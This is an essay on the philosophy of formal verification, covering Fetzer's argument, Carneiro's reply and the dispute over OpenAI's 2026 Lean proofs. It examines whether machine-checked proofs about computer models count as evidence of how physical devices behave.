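# Whether machine-checked proofs about finite computing systems are evidence of physical behaviour

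## What a machine-checked proof about a computer proves

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking each step against fixed axioms and rules of inference. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed the first one, Automath, in 1967. Mathematicians now use successors such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle to check research-level theorems. Engineers use the same programs to prove that a circuit adds correctly, or that a piece of software never reads outside its own memory.

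The engineers' theorems are about mathematical objects such as functions, sequences of bits and sets of states, but the engineers care about a piece of silicon that draws current, warms up and sometimes fails. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over what, if anything, such a theorem gives us reason to believe about the silicon. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing several things that the phrase "verified computer" conflates.

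### Kernel, specification, model and device

A proof assistant is a large program, but most of it can contain bugs without doing harm, because whether a proof is accepted depends on a small component, the kernel, that checks each inference. (This is different from an operating system kernel, such as the verified program seL4.) If the automation that helps a user find a proof produces an invalid one, the kernel will reject it, as Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. Kernels can be very short. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) gives the length of the HOL Light proof assistant's kernel as 200 lines. The kernel's check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. In the project that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, the Lean kernel checks proofs written by AI systems and no human reviews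 any of them.

A proof about a computing system requires two descriptions in the formal language. A specification is a formal statement of what the system is supposed to do, and a formal model is a mathematical description of the circuit, the program or its environment. The theorem is that the model satisfies the specification. The two descriptions can look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, following the philosopher Raymond Turner, distinguishes them by what engineers correct when there is a mismatch. If a system departs from its specification, they correct the system, but if it departs from a model of it, they correct the model. Both descriptions are distinct from the device, which is the physical object that runs.

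A specification can leave out things that matter. Viper was a microprocessor that a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. Cohn recounts in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that its most abstract specification described how memory and the visible registers change when the chip executes each type of instruction. It did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip from outside, so no proof against that specification could show that Viper resets properly. Boldo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the specification of a random number generator requires only a function that takes no input and returns a value between 0 and 1. A function that always returns the same number in that range satisfies the specification, and a kernel will accept the proof that it does.

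Models describe a device only down to some level of detail. The hardware proofs in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* reach an unusually low level. The Lean kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files. Separate equivalence checkers then compare those files with code in Verilog, a hardware description language, and the Verilog with a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections. The netlist is still a description from which a factory has yet to make anything.

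### From a derivation to a device

When a kernel accepts a proof about an adding circuit, people can easily draw three conclusions at once. The weakest is that a derivation exists, meaning that permitted inferences lead from the axioms to a certain formula. A stronger conclusion is that the formal model outputs the correct sum on every run. The strongest is that this particular chip will output the correct sum when someone switches it on tomorrow.

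A proof assistant is built to establish that a derivation exists. Avigad and colleagues describe "a very strong guarantee" that the formal claim has a formal proof from the axioms, and they limit the guarantee to that. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises checking that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, since any other entry means that the proof has a gap, rests on an extra assumption or trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The kernel is software on a physical machine and could contain an error, though independent checkers can check the same derivation.

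A checked proof of a formula supports a conclusion about the model's behaviour only if someone knows what the formula means. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) argues that a machine can check whether a text is a derivation but cannot determine what it proves, because that requires comparing the formula with an informal idea in somebody's head. Avigad and colleagues give the example of a formula that appears to state that x times y equals y times x. If the library's definition of "times" fails to capture multiplication, a valid proof of the formula does not prove that multiplication is commutative. To avoid this kind of mistake, on Pollack's account, a reader needs to understand the final statement, the definitions it uses and any outstanding assumptions, but can leave the body of the proof to the checker.

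A finite proof can cover every run of a program. Zach (2024), in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, gives the example of a loop that starts with x = 1 and adds 1 to x as long as x is less than 5. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves, which here is that x is at most 5. The invariant holds at the start. A pass takes place only if x is less than 5, so x + 1 is at most 5 and the invariant still holds afterwards. When the loop stops, x is at most 5 and no longer less than 5, so x is 5. The proof doesn't require running the loop, and the same reasoning works if 5 is replaced by five billion. Boldo and colleagues describe such verification as done once and covering all future executions of a program.

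A machine-checked proof about a program does not by itself establish what happens when the program runs, because a program also has "a concrete behavior once executed". A compiler may translate the program wrongly, the processor may have a design flaw, or electromagnetic interference may flip a bit in memory. A conclusion about the chip therefore also requires the correspondence assumption, which is that the device's behaviour matches its formal model in the respects that matter to the theorem. This is an empirical claim that a proof checker's kernel cannot check.

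Premises support a conclusion deductively if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. They support it inductively if they make it more probable but it could still be false. (Mathematical induction, which appears below, is a deductive method despite its name.) The axioms support the theorem deductively. The theorem and the correspondence assumption together support the prediction about the chip deductively, because if the model always adds correctly and the chip does what the model does, the chip adds correctly. But the correspondence assumption itself has only inductive support, from tests of the chip, the factory's record and the physics of transistors, so any doubt about it is also a reason to doubt the prediction.

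So a proof by itself cannot guarantee anything about a device, if a guarantee must exclude error. Boldo and colleagues, who verify programs, write that perfect certainty is unachievable. Evidence is a lower standard, because it only has to rationally raise the probability of a claim, and a claim with excellent evidence can still be false. The serious disagreement is about whether a proof counts as evidence of how a device will behave.

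### Why it matters that computers are finite

A computer with k bits of storage can be in at most 2^k different states. If it runs without outside input and each state fixes the next, then within 2^k steps it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. One could in principle list the whole run and check whether the machine ever halts or prints a wrong answer. Outside inputs make the search larger, but it stays finite as long as the machine can receive only finitely many different inputs at each step. Every such property of a finite machine is therefore decidable in principle. This is not true of the idealised machines with unlimited memory that Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. Zach notes that most practical problems in computer science concern finite domains, so engineers can state them without the logical words "for all" and "there exists" and give them to fast automatic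 solvers.

A proof assistant can sometimes carry out the enumeration itself. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice, and the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves this for numbers below 10^14. General lemmas narrow the search, and Lean's kernel does the remaining calculations, which leave seven candidates for the first of the three numbers. One is 25, because 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³ are both powerful, but 26 = 2 × 13 is not. The other six also fail because the middle number is not powerful.

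Most computing systems have too many possible states to check exhaustively in practice, even when their properties are decidable in principle. One kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Even a 64-bit adder, a circuit that outputs the sum of two 64-bit numbers, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. Testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, and the universe is little more than 10^10 years old. Even a completed test would show only how the circuit had behaved so far.

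A proof by mathematical induction on the number of bits avoids the enumeration. In the simplest design, the adder is a row of identical cells, one for each binary digit. A cell receives one digit from each number, a and b, along with a carry c from its neighbour, and it outputs a sum digit s and a new carry c′. It is built so that

a + b + c = s + 2c′.

Each of a, b and c is 0 or 1, so there are eight cases, and anyone can check them by hand. With no carry coming in, the equation also shows that a row of one cell adds correctly. Now suppose that a row of n cells does. That is, for any two n-digit numbers X and Y, the digits S that come out and the final carry c satisfy X + Y = S + 2^n·c. Attach one more cell, which receives the new leading digits a and b. The numbers to add are now X + 2^n·a and Y + 2^n·b, and their total is

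S + 2^n·(a + b + c) = S + 2^n·(s + 2c′) = (S + 2^n·s) + 2^(n+1)·c′.

The right side is the longer row's output digits and carry, so the longer row also adds correctly. It follows that rows of every length do, including the row of 64. For the model, eight cases and a line of algebra therefore replace 2^128 tests. A cell in this model is a function on the numbers 0 and 1, with no voltage, temperature or delay.

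### A true theorem and a false prediction

A prediction can fail even on a device that works perfectly, not just on broken hardware as in the adder example. A second example shows this, starting from a search that the mathematician Timothy Chow (2016) discusses in *The unreasonable soundness of mathematics*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. A program searches pairs of positive integers A and B for one with A² = 2B².

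There is no such pair; this is the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational. The factor 2 occurs an even number of times in any square, so it occurs an odd number of times in 2B². Since a whole number can be broken into primes in only one way, A² and 2B² are never the same number. Any of the proof assistants mentioned so far can check this argument, and the obvious prediction is that the search will never print anything.

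If the search runs on a device with 8-bit registers, each register can store only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. When a result is larger, the device keeps the remainder after division by 256, so 255 + 1 becomes 0. The program eventually reaches A = B = 16. A² is then 256 and 2B² is 512, so the registers for both hold 0. The program finds them equal and prints A = 16, B = 16 as a solution.

The prediction was false even though the theorem is true, no transistor failed, and no kernel accepted a bad proof. The correspondence assumption failed because the theorem was about integers, while the device computes remainders. This was an error in the choice of model, which better mathematics can fix.

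The following theorem does fit the device. For A and B between 1 and 255, A² and 2B² leave the same remainder after division by 256 exactly when 16 divides both A and B. The proof again counts factors of 2. If 16 divides both numbers, then 256 divides both A² and 2B², and both remainders are 0. Conversely, if the remainders agree, then 256, or 2^8, divides the difference between A² and 2B². The factor 2 occurs an even number of times in A² and an odd number of times in 2B². Because these counts differ, the difference contains exactly as many 2s as the smaller count. The smaller count must therefore be at least 8, so A and B each contain at least four 2s and are divisible by 16. There are 15 multiples of 16 in the range, so the corrected prediction is that a full search prints 225 of the 65,025 pairs.

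Another option is to keep the theorem about integers and change the device. The largest number in this search is 2 × 255², or 130,050. If the program stores its products in 32-bit registers, no product wraps, so the remainders are the integers themselves and the program prints nothing.

A wider register can also hide the mistake. With 64-bit arithmetic throughout and a search over all 64-bit values, the first false solution is A = B = 2^32, a little over four billion. A program that checked a billion pairs a second, in increasing order of the larger number in each pair, would take about 585 years to reach it. Until then, every observation would agree with the incorrect model of the device.

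People who verify real systems therefore tend to include the machine's arithmetic in the model from the start. Avigad and colleagues prove a theorem about the Cairo virtual machine, a simple processor design used to certify computations on a blockchain. Its registers hold integers modulo the prime 2^251 + 17·2^192 + 1. The processor can add and multiply these values but cannot test which of two is greater, and the Lean definitions include the same restriction. Where Avigad and colleagues chose not to model part of the surrounding code, they include its correctness as a hypothesis of the theorem.

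Applying the theorem about remainders to the 8-bit chip still requires assuming that the chip computes remainders modulo 256. This is a far better assumption than the one it replaces, because an engineer could try all 65,536 possible 8-bit multiplications in well under a second, and the makers designed the chip to compute these remainders. But it is still a claim about a physical object, and in particular about what that object will do next time. Chow pictures two computers side by side, one running the search and the other checking the proof. They need not share any parts or exchange any signals. Why should the result from the computer checking the proof give anyone a reason to expect any particular behaviour from the one running the search?

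## The view that proofs are about models and never about machines

One answer to Chow's question is that a proof should not count as evidence of physical behaviour, because it is about symbols or abstract structures, and nobody can learn how a physical object will behave by reasoning about those.

The argument began in 1979 with a different complaint, that nobody reads the proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and build on it. They argued that a proof that a program is correct is too long and tedious for anyone to put through this process, so nobody has the usual reason to believe it.

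Mathematicians can miss errors when they read a proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however tedious, which largely answers the complaint that mathematicians don't read machine-checked proofs, although somebody still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions. But even if every mathematician had read the proof, it would be about a program's text rather than a running computer.

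### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer made that point in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in the same magazine in 1988. Verifiers can change their habits of reading each other's proofs, but Fetzer thought that verification faced an obstacle that no change of habit could remove. His main opponent was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who held that programming is a mathematical activity and that programmers can derive programs from their specifications by mathematical laws.

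Fetzer's first premise is that the word "program" can mean either an abstract structure or a physical pattern in a computer's memory. The abstract structure is a series of instructions whose meaning people fix by definition. The physical pattern causes a processor to do things and, unlike the abstract structure, takes up space and can decay.

He then argues that proof applies only to the abstract structure. The loop from the previous section adds 1 to x until x is 5. The proof relies on the premise that the instruction "add 1 to x" makes x larger by one. That premise cannot be false, because it is part of the instruction's definition. The conclusion is just as certain, but it applies only to the instruction as defined.

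Claims about the physical pattern, by contrast, are empirical and fallible. To conclude anything about a processor, a verifier has to replace the definition with a premise such as "when this processor executes its add instruction, the number in this register increases by one". Tests and physics support that premise, though the next execution could be an exception. Fetzer accepted that people can reason validly from such premises, but argued that their conclusion is then no more certain than the premises.

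He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Mixing liquids illustrates the reasoning. A litre of water and a litre of alcohol make less than two litres of mixture. Only measurement could show that the volumes of these liquids don't add the way numbers do, and nobody who measures this gives up the theorem that 1 + 1 = 2.

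Three years earlier, *The Limits of Correctness*, by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, had described a different gap. Smith asked whether the world is as the program's designers described it, whereas Fetzer asked whether a processor does what the program's definition requires. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon, which its designers had not taken into account. This could have happened even if every component worked as designed and the program matched its specification exactly.

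Smith argued that this danger is permanent. Every model leaves things out, because a complete description would be useless, but a computer connected to a radar or a missile acts in the real world, which includes whatever the model omits. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how programs and sentences relate to models, but no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. "Proved correct" therefore means that a program agrees with a specification somebody wrote, which may not be what anybody wanted. Smith was right that no general theory exists, but people can have good evidence about a particular model without one, and once engineers know about the Moon, they can add it to the model.

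### No guarantee, or no evidence?

Fetzer's premises establish that no proof guarantees what a device will do, because the correspondence assumption has only inductive support. It doesn't follow that a proof is no evidence about a device, which is a much stronger claim.

Concluding that proofs about models are no evidence about machines requires another premise, and two candidates rule out too much. The first is that a result about one thing is never evidence about a different thing. This would mean that tide tables are no evidence about the sea, yet sailors who consult them run aground less often. The second is that an argument with an uncertain premise gives its conclusion no support. This would leave nearly everything people believe about the physical world without support, including Fetzer's own premise that processors sometimes fail.

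Suppose a factory makes two kinds of adder from the same transistors on the same production line. A kernel has accepted a proof that one design always adds correctly, and a proof that the other gives the wrong sum for one particular pair of numbers. An engineer who has to bet on which chip will add that pair correctly should obviously choose the one with the correct design, even though neither theorem contains a claim about silicon. She also needs confidence that the factory's chips follow their designs, but she has the same confidence in both chips, so only the theorems can explain her preference.

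I suspect that the no-evidence claim owes some of its appeal to a true claim that resembles it.

A proof about the design gives no reason to think that the silicon follows the design. But the proof and evidence that the factory follows the design together give reason to expect the silicon to behave as proved. Someone who forgets this can easily conclude that the proof gives no reason to expect anything of the silicon.

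A better argument for the no-evidence claim is that a theorem could not have been false, so it is hard to see how learning it can change the probability of anything. But this puzzle comes from the nature of mathematical truth. It would arise even if programs were not ambiguous in the way Fetzer describes, and his premises do not settle it.

### Replies to Fetzer

In 1989 *Communications of the ACM* printed angry letters about Fetzer's article. Ten researchers signed one that condemned the editors for publishing it and complained that he had misrepresented the aims of verification. Verifiers already knew that their proofs were about models, and Hoare had written in 1969 that the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in a verified program. Anyone who replies this way accepts that no proof is a guarantee and objects only that Fetzer presented the point as new.

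Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, thinks even the no-guarantee claim is slightly too strong. In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2019) considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true" and so permits any behaviour. A one-step proof shows that the program satisfies it, and no physical fault can make that conclusion false, because even a chip that melts satisfies it. Ladkin thinks Fetzer went wrong by leaving specifications out of his argument.

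This is a valid counterexample to the claim that no proof guarantees anything about a device, but it covers only specifications that permit every outcome, which give no information about what will happen. If a specification excludes even one physical outcome, such as a wrong sum in a register, whether the chip satisfies it depends on the chip. Fetzer's conclusion therefore still holds for every specification that an engineer would have reason to write.

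The philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord accuses Fetzer of refuting himself, like someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. One way to spell out the charge is that Fetzer's own deduction took place in a brain, which is also a physical object that can malfunction. If physical fallibility deprives verifiers of certainty, it deprives Fetzer of it too. He could accept this, since a conclusion can be true even if he isn't certain of it. The charge is a stronger objection to the claim that proofs give no evidence about machines. If the output of a fallible physical process could never support anything, reading Fetzer's argument would give nobody a reason to believe it.

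The logician Jon Barwise, who also replied in 1989, treated verification as a branch of applied mathematics. He warned against the "fallacy of identification", treating a thing and its mathematical model as the same. In his view, Fetzer had noticed a real mistake, but one that people can make wherever they apply mathematics.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, developed the comparison with physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He points out that Newton proved propositions about planets from his three laws. Strictly, those propositions are about a mathematical model of the planets, and nobody can be certain that the planets will follow it tomorrow. Physicists still use such theorems to predict eclipses. If theorems about models were irrelevant to the world, theoretical physics and program verification would both be pointless.

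This seems to me the decisive reply to the no-evidence claim, although physics and computing differ in a way that Paulson himself brings up.

Programmers often rely on assumptions they know to be false, for example that the compiler and the hardware never fail. People who verify security software typically assume that nobody can break the encryption. The security researchers Toby Murray and Paul van Oorschot call such assumptions the fine print of a proof. Paulson thinks somebody has to deal with each of them, by formal verification or other means.

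On this account, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing, and the people who verify real systems don't want to. Paulson asked his colleague Gerwin Klein what developers still test in seL4, a verified operating system kernel. They test code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations that the proof does not cover. They also test verified code to measure its speed and to check that its interface is what they intended.

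Testing cannot replace proof. Someone who drives a car for an hour can judge fairly well how it will manage a steep hill. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Small differences in input can produce completely different behaviour, so a successful test supports few conclusions about untested cases unless something connects them to the tested ones, as the theorem does for the 64-bit adder.

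### The regress of formal statements

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) applies Fetzer's argument to pure mathematics. It replaces the physical machine with an informal mathematical question, as mathematicians understand it from papers, seminars and examples. Like Pollack, Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can check that a formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking.

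Their reason is that checking by machine whether a formal statement S is faithful to an informal question Q leads to a regress. A machine can compare S only with another formal statement, so somebody has to write a formal version of Q, called S′. Someone then has to check that S′ is faithful to Q, which is the same problem again. The regress can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what Q means.

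The mistakes that such a judgement has to catch can be very small. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales's proof bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where the second term shrinks as the ball grows. Kallel and El Louadi recount a later observation that Hales's constant c depended on the arrangement of the spheres, although the intended statement had a single constant for all arrangements. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant".

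Like Fetzer's original argument, the regress rules out a guarantee but not evidence. Two mathematicians could formalise Q independently, and a proof assistant could check a proof that their versions are equivalent. Both versions might still be wrong, but only if both mathematicians had made equivalent mistakes. People can also prove that a definition gives the right answer in familiar cases. A person must still make the final judgement about whether the formalisation is correct, but these proofs help considerably.

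### OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of its models found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The Lean proofs contain no unproved steps and use only Lean's three standard axioms.

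Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements at 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one per cent of the total. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. The statements are short but hard to assess, because they contain 218 definitions written for the purpose. The files import Lean's mathematical library but define many central notions afresh. For example, the statement of one result about computational difficulty has its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Years of use have tested the library's definitions, but a reader has to compare each new one with its standard meaning.

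OpenAI's records list the review status of the files as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, though they acknowledge that someone may have read them without recording it.

The most disputed of the ten results concerns a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. A group is a set with an operation that combines its elements. For example, the symmetries of a shape form a group, and two of them are combined by performing one after the other. Each group has a larger object built from it, called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups that meet two conditions. The first is that the group is ICC, which means that it is infinite and that for every element g except the identity, there are infinitely many different elements hgh⁻¹, where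 h is in the group. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how the group can act on certain spaces. OpenAI claimed to have found different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra, which would refute the conjecture.

J. L. Nielsen published a critique within a day. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, 梦晨 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that Nielsen had traced 37,000 lines of Lean code and claimed that one of the groups meets neither condition. Nielsen objected that the lemmas about infinite sets deal with a transformed object, while the original group has central elements. An element z is central if hz = zh for every h. Then hzh⁻¹ is always z, so the set of elements hzh⁻¹ has only one member, and a group with a central element other than the identity is not ICC. Nielsen had not independently checked whether the other group is ICC. A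 mathematician at OpenAI publicly rejected the critique, and commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory.

The critique is difficult to reconcile with what a kernel does. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Yet they describe the dispute as being about whether the lemmas apply to the groups used in the proof, and they leave that question to experts. A kernel checks whether the lemmas apply, and it rejects the proof if a lemma is about a different object. Even if the groups in the code were not the ones in the manuscript, the conjecture would still be refuted, because any groups with the required properties refute it.

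It is more reasonable to worry about the definitions. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) considers only spaces at the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters. For a countable group, one whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a short argument shows that it does not. Property (T) requires that if certain elements of the group barely move some vector, then the whole group leaves some non-zero vector fixed. A countable group can move any one vector to only countably many places. The smallest closed subspace containing those places has an exact copy at the lowest level, so the definition already covers it, and a fixed vector there is also fixed in the larger space. Although this argument answers a question about what the definition means, it is mathematics and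 could itself be formalised.

Since August, the case against the conjecture has rested on more than OpenAI's Lean files. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a separate counterexample, found mainly by AI systems and then checked by Zhou. Zhou also explains in ordinary mathematical terms why the two groups in OpenAI's basic pair are different: one contains an element whose fourth power is the first to equal the identity, and the other contains no such element. Weisstein's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* in the online encyclopedia MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. The critique was still circulating on 13 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted its abstract, including the sentence "The conjecture remains open."

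The conjecture is therefore probably false, and the most useful evidence for outsiders is an argument that people can read. Kallel and El Louadi wrote in late August that no specialist had publicly explained what the 223 lines of the Connes statement mean. Mathematicians were still paying attention to the ten results. OpenAI had also constructed a non-sofic group, roughly a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Fournier-Facio (2026) explains the method behind that construction in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* and uses it to produce examples of a new kind.

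Later releases include clearer cases of Lean statements that do not match the papers. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 more claimed proofs, with Lean versions for about 42 per cent of the accompanying papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported technical problems in a handful of the Lean statements, all easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told the magazine that some of the formal theorems appeared weaker than the claims in the papers, though he had not confirmed this. In a study published the same day, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably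 contains a different solution.

No instrument can measure whether a formula means what Connes had in mind, so the regress has to end in somebody's judgement. But an engineer who doubts that a chip matches its model can put voltages on its inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs are wrong, she can change the chip until it matches the model, whereas an astronomer whose model fails cannot change the planets.

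## The view that a proof predicts what a device built to match its model will do

Mario Carneiro based his answer to Chow, which he posted to the same mailing list in 2016, on the freedom to change the chip. Carneiro, who later designed a proof checker called Metamath Zero, argued that engineers start from a model and build a computer to fit it, rather than finding a computer and then modelling it. He counts a computer as working if its behaviour matches the model closely enough, and for long enough, for its users' purposes.

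If he is right, his view explains why a proof checked on one computer gives a reason to expect something of a second computer that shares no parts with it. Engineers built the second computer, which runs the search, to behave like a certain model. The theorem is about that model, so it also indicates what the second computer will do, provided that the engineers succeeded. The first computer only shows that the theorem has a proof.

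Carneiro states the prediction in conditional form: as long as the searching computer satisfies its specification, it will never find a counterexample to the theorem. If it does report one, the hardware has failed or reached a limit, or somebody has implemented the specification wrongly. (He also argued that if the match held and the prediction still failed, the axioms would have to be contradictory.)

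### An AND gate

Chow doubted that someone who finds the phrase "abstract machine" meaningless could check a real machine against one. Carneiro replied with the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. A real gate receives voltages, so its designers choose one range of voltages that counts as 0 and another that counts as 1, with a band in between that counts as neither. In TTL, a family of chips common from the 1960s, an input of up to 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input of at least 2 volts counts as 1.

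These ranges define a map r from voltages to digits. For example, r(0.3) = 0 and r(3.1) = 1, while r(1.4) is undefined. Let v and w be the two input voltages, and let g(v, w) be the output voltage at which the gate settles. The gate meets its specification if

r(g(v, w)) = r(v) AND r(w)

for all valid v and w. On the left, the gate runs and somebody then reads its output as a digit. On the right, somebody reads the inputs as digits and then applies the rule. With inputs of 3.1 and 0.3 volts, the output should be a voltage that reads as 0, because 1 AND 0 is 0.

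Anyone with a voltmeter can test this prediction, whatever they think about the existence of abstract machines. There are four combinations of digits, but each digit can be represented by any voltage in a continuous range, so the tester has to rely on a representative sample of voltages.

The same condition applies to a whole computer. Let s be the computer's physical state, R(s) the abstract state that s represents, H(s) the physical state one clock step later, and C the model's rule for getting from one abstract state to the next. The condition is

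R(H(s)) = C(R(s)).

If it holds at every state that the computer passes through, it extends from one step to any number of steps. After two steps, for instance,

R(H(H(s))) = C(R(H(s))) = C(C(R(s))).

Suppose a theorem shows that no run of the model prints a solution. A physical computer that starts in a matching state and meets the condition at every step will not print one either. Showing that it meets the condition at every step is difficult, because tests can reach only a small fraction of the possible states.

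*Computational Intention* (Turner 2020) gives essentially the same condition and adds that every abstract state must have a physical state that represents it. No finite device can meet this requirement for a model whose registers hold arbitrary integers.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, draw the condition as a square. The model's rule is the top side, the physical process is the bottom side, and the two vertical sides map physical states to abstract ones. The square commutes if both routes from the physical starting state to the abstract final state give the same result. In physics the two results rarely agree exactly, so Horsman and colleagues allow a difference of up to ε. The acceptable ε depends on the purpose. A student repeating a standard measurement can accept a larger ε than a team searching for the Higgs boson.

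People normally use a computer because they don't know the answer. In an example from Horsman and colleagues, six friends split a £50 restaurant bill with a calculator app. Someone types in 50/6, the phone's circuits run, and the display shows the result. The friends use the physical process to learn the result of the abstract calculation. Someone who uses a theorem to predict the display makes the opposite inference, from the abstract calculation to the physical result.

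Both uses depend on the same square, so it would be strange to accept the display as evidence about 50/6 but deny that arithmetic is evidence about the display. The same applies to a proof assistant. Anyone who sees the word "accepted" on a screen and concludes that a derivation exists is assuming that the computer behaved as the kernel's code requires. Someone who thinks that theorems are never evidence about machines therefore has to explain why the computer's output is evidence that a derivation exists.

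### Why small errors do not add up

If each step of a calculation has a tolerance of ε, the result after a thousand steps can be wrong by 1,000ε, or by more if later steps magnify earlier errors. Horsman and colleagues warn that designers of unconventional computers, whose basic operations match the model only approximately, would have to allow for this accumulated error. Digital circuits avoid it because every gate restores the signal to the standard level for a 0 or a 1.

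In TTL, the rules for outputs are stricter than the rules for inputs. A gate must output at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1, but the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2 volts as a 1. Electrical noise can therefore shift the voltage on a wire by up to 0.4 volts without changing the digit. The next gate draws its output current from the power supply, so it does not pass on the shifted voltage. If a 0 reaches an AND gate at 0.7 volts, the gate's output is again at most 0.4 volts.

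The error shrinks because, within either valid range, even a large change in the gate's input hardly affects its output. If one input is held at 1 and the other rises slowly from zero, the output stays close to its low level, jumps when the rising input crosses the middle band, and then stays close to its high level. In the middle band a tiny change has a large effect, so designers keep signals out of it. A signal changing from 0 to 1 still has to cross the band, so most circuits use a clock to delay each reading until the voltages have settled.

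By induction, a circuit can have any number of layers without an error in its digits. Suppose that the circuit's inputs are valid and that noise never shifts a voltage by more than 0.4 volts. The gates in the first layer receive valid inputs, so their outputs meet the stricter rule. Noise may shift these outputs, but they are still valid inputs for the second layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Every wire then carries the same digit as in the model, even though the voltages are all slightly off.

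This reasoning assumes that gates behave the same way in a circuit as they do on a test bench. Abstract gates behave the same way everywhere by definition, but a physical gate that passes its test might fail in a circuit because it has to supply current to too many other gates, or because its neighbours heat it up. Horsman and colleagues therefore require tested theories both of each gate and of how gates combine.

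Carneiro also assumes that the parts fail rarely enough. If a gate errs in one operation with probability at most q, the probability of any error in N operations is at most Nq. A chip with a billion gates, each operating a billion times a second, performs 3.6 × 10^21 gate operations in an hour. q must be no more than about 3 × 10^-25 for this bound to limit the chance of an error in that hour to one in a thousand.

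Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing a single gate, because even a billion tests a second for a hundred years would total only about 3 × 10^18. The evidence has to come from the physics of electrical noise and from the record of complete chips, which use all their gates at once. Carneiro's account of testing small parts and then combining them leaves out this evidence.

### Five levels at which a proof can stop

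The correspondence assumption has to cover any part of a computer that a proof leaves out. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) lists five points where a proof that a program is correct could stop.

At the highest level, the proof is about a logical rendering of the code, a mathematical object that somebody wrote to represent the program. Relying on the proof means assuming that this rendering is faithful. At the second level, the proof is about the code itself, interpreted according to a logical description of the programming language, but it doesn't cover the compiler. At the third level, it is about the machine code that the compiler produces, given an instruction set architecture, the description of a processor's instructions. The processor itself could still depart from that description. At the fourth level, the proof covers the computer down to its logic gates, and at the fifth, it covers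 the process of manufacturing the chip, relative to some electrical or physical model.

Even a proof at the fifth level needs the empirical assumptions that the physical model is correct about the materials and that the factory carried out the process properly on this particular piece of silicon. So extending a proof downwards never eliminates the correspondence assumption. But it can make the assumption much safer, because every chip from a factory is a test of the physics of that factory's transistors, whereas a hand-written rendering of one program may have had very few tests.

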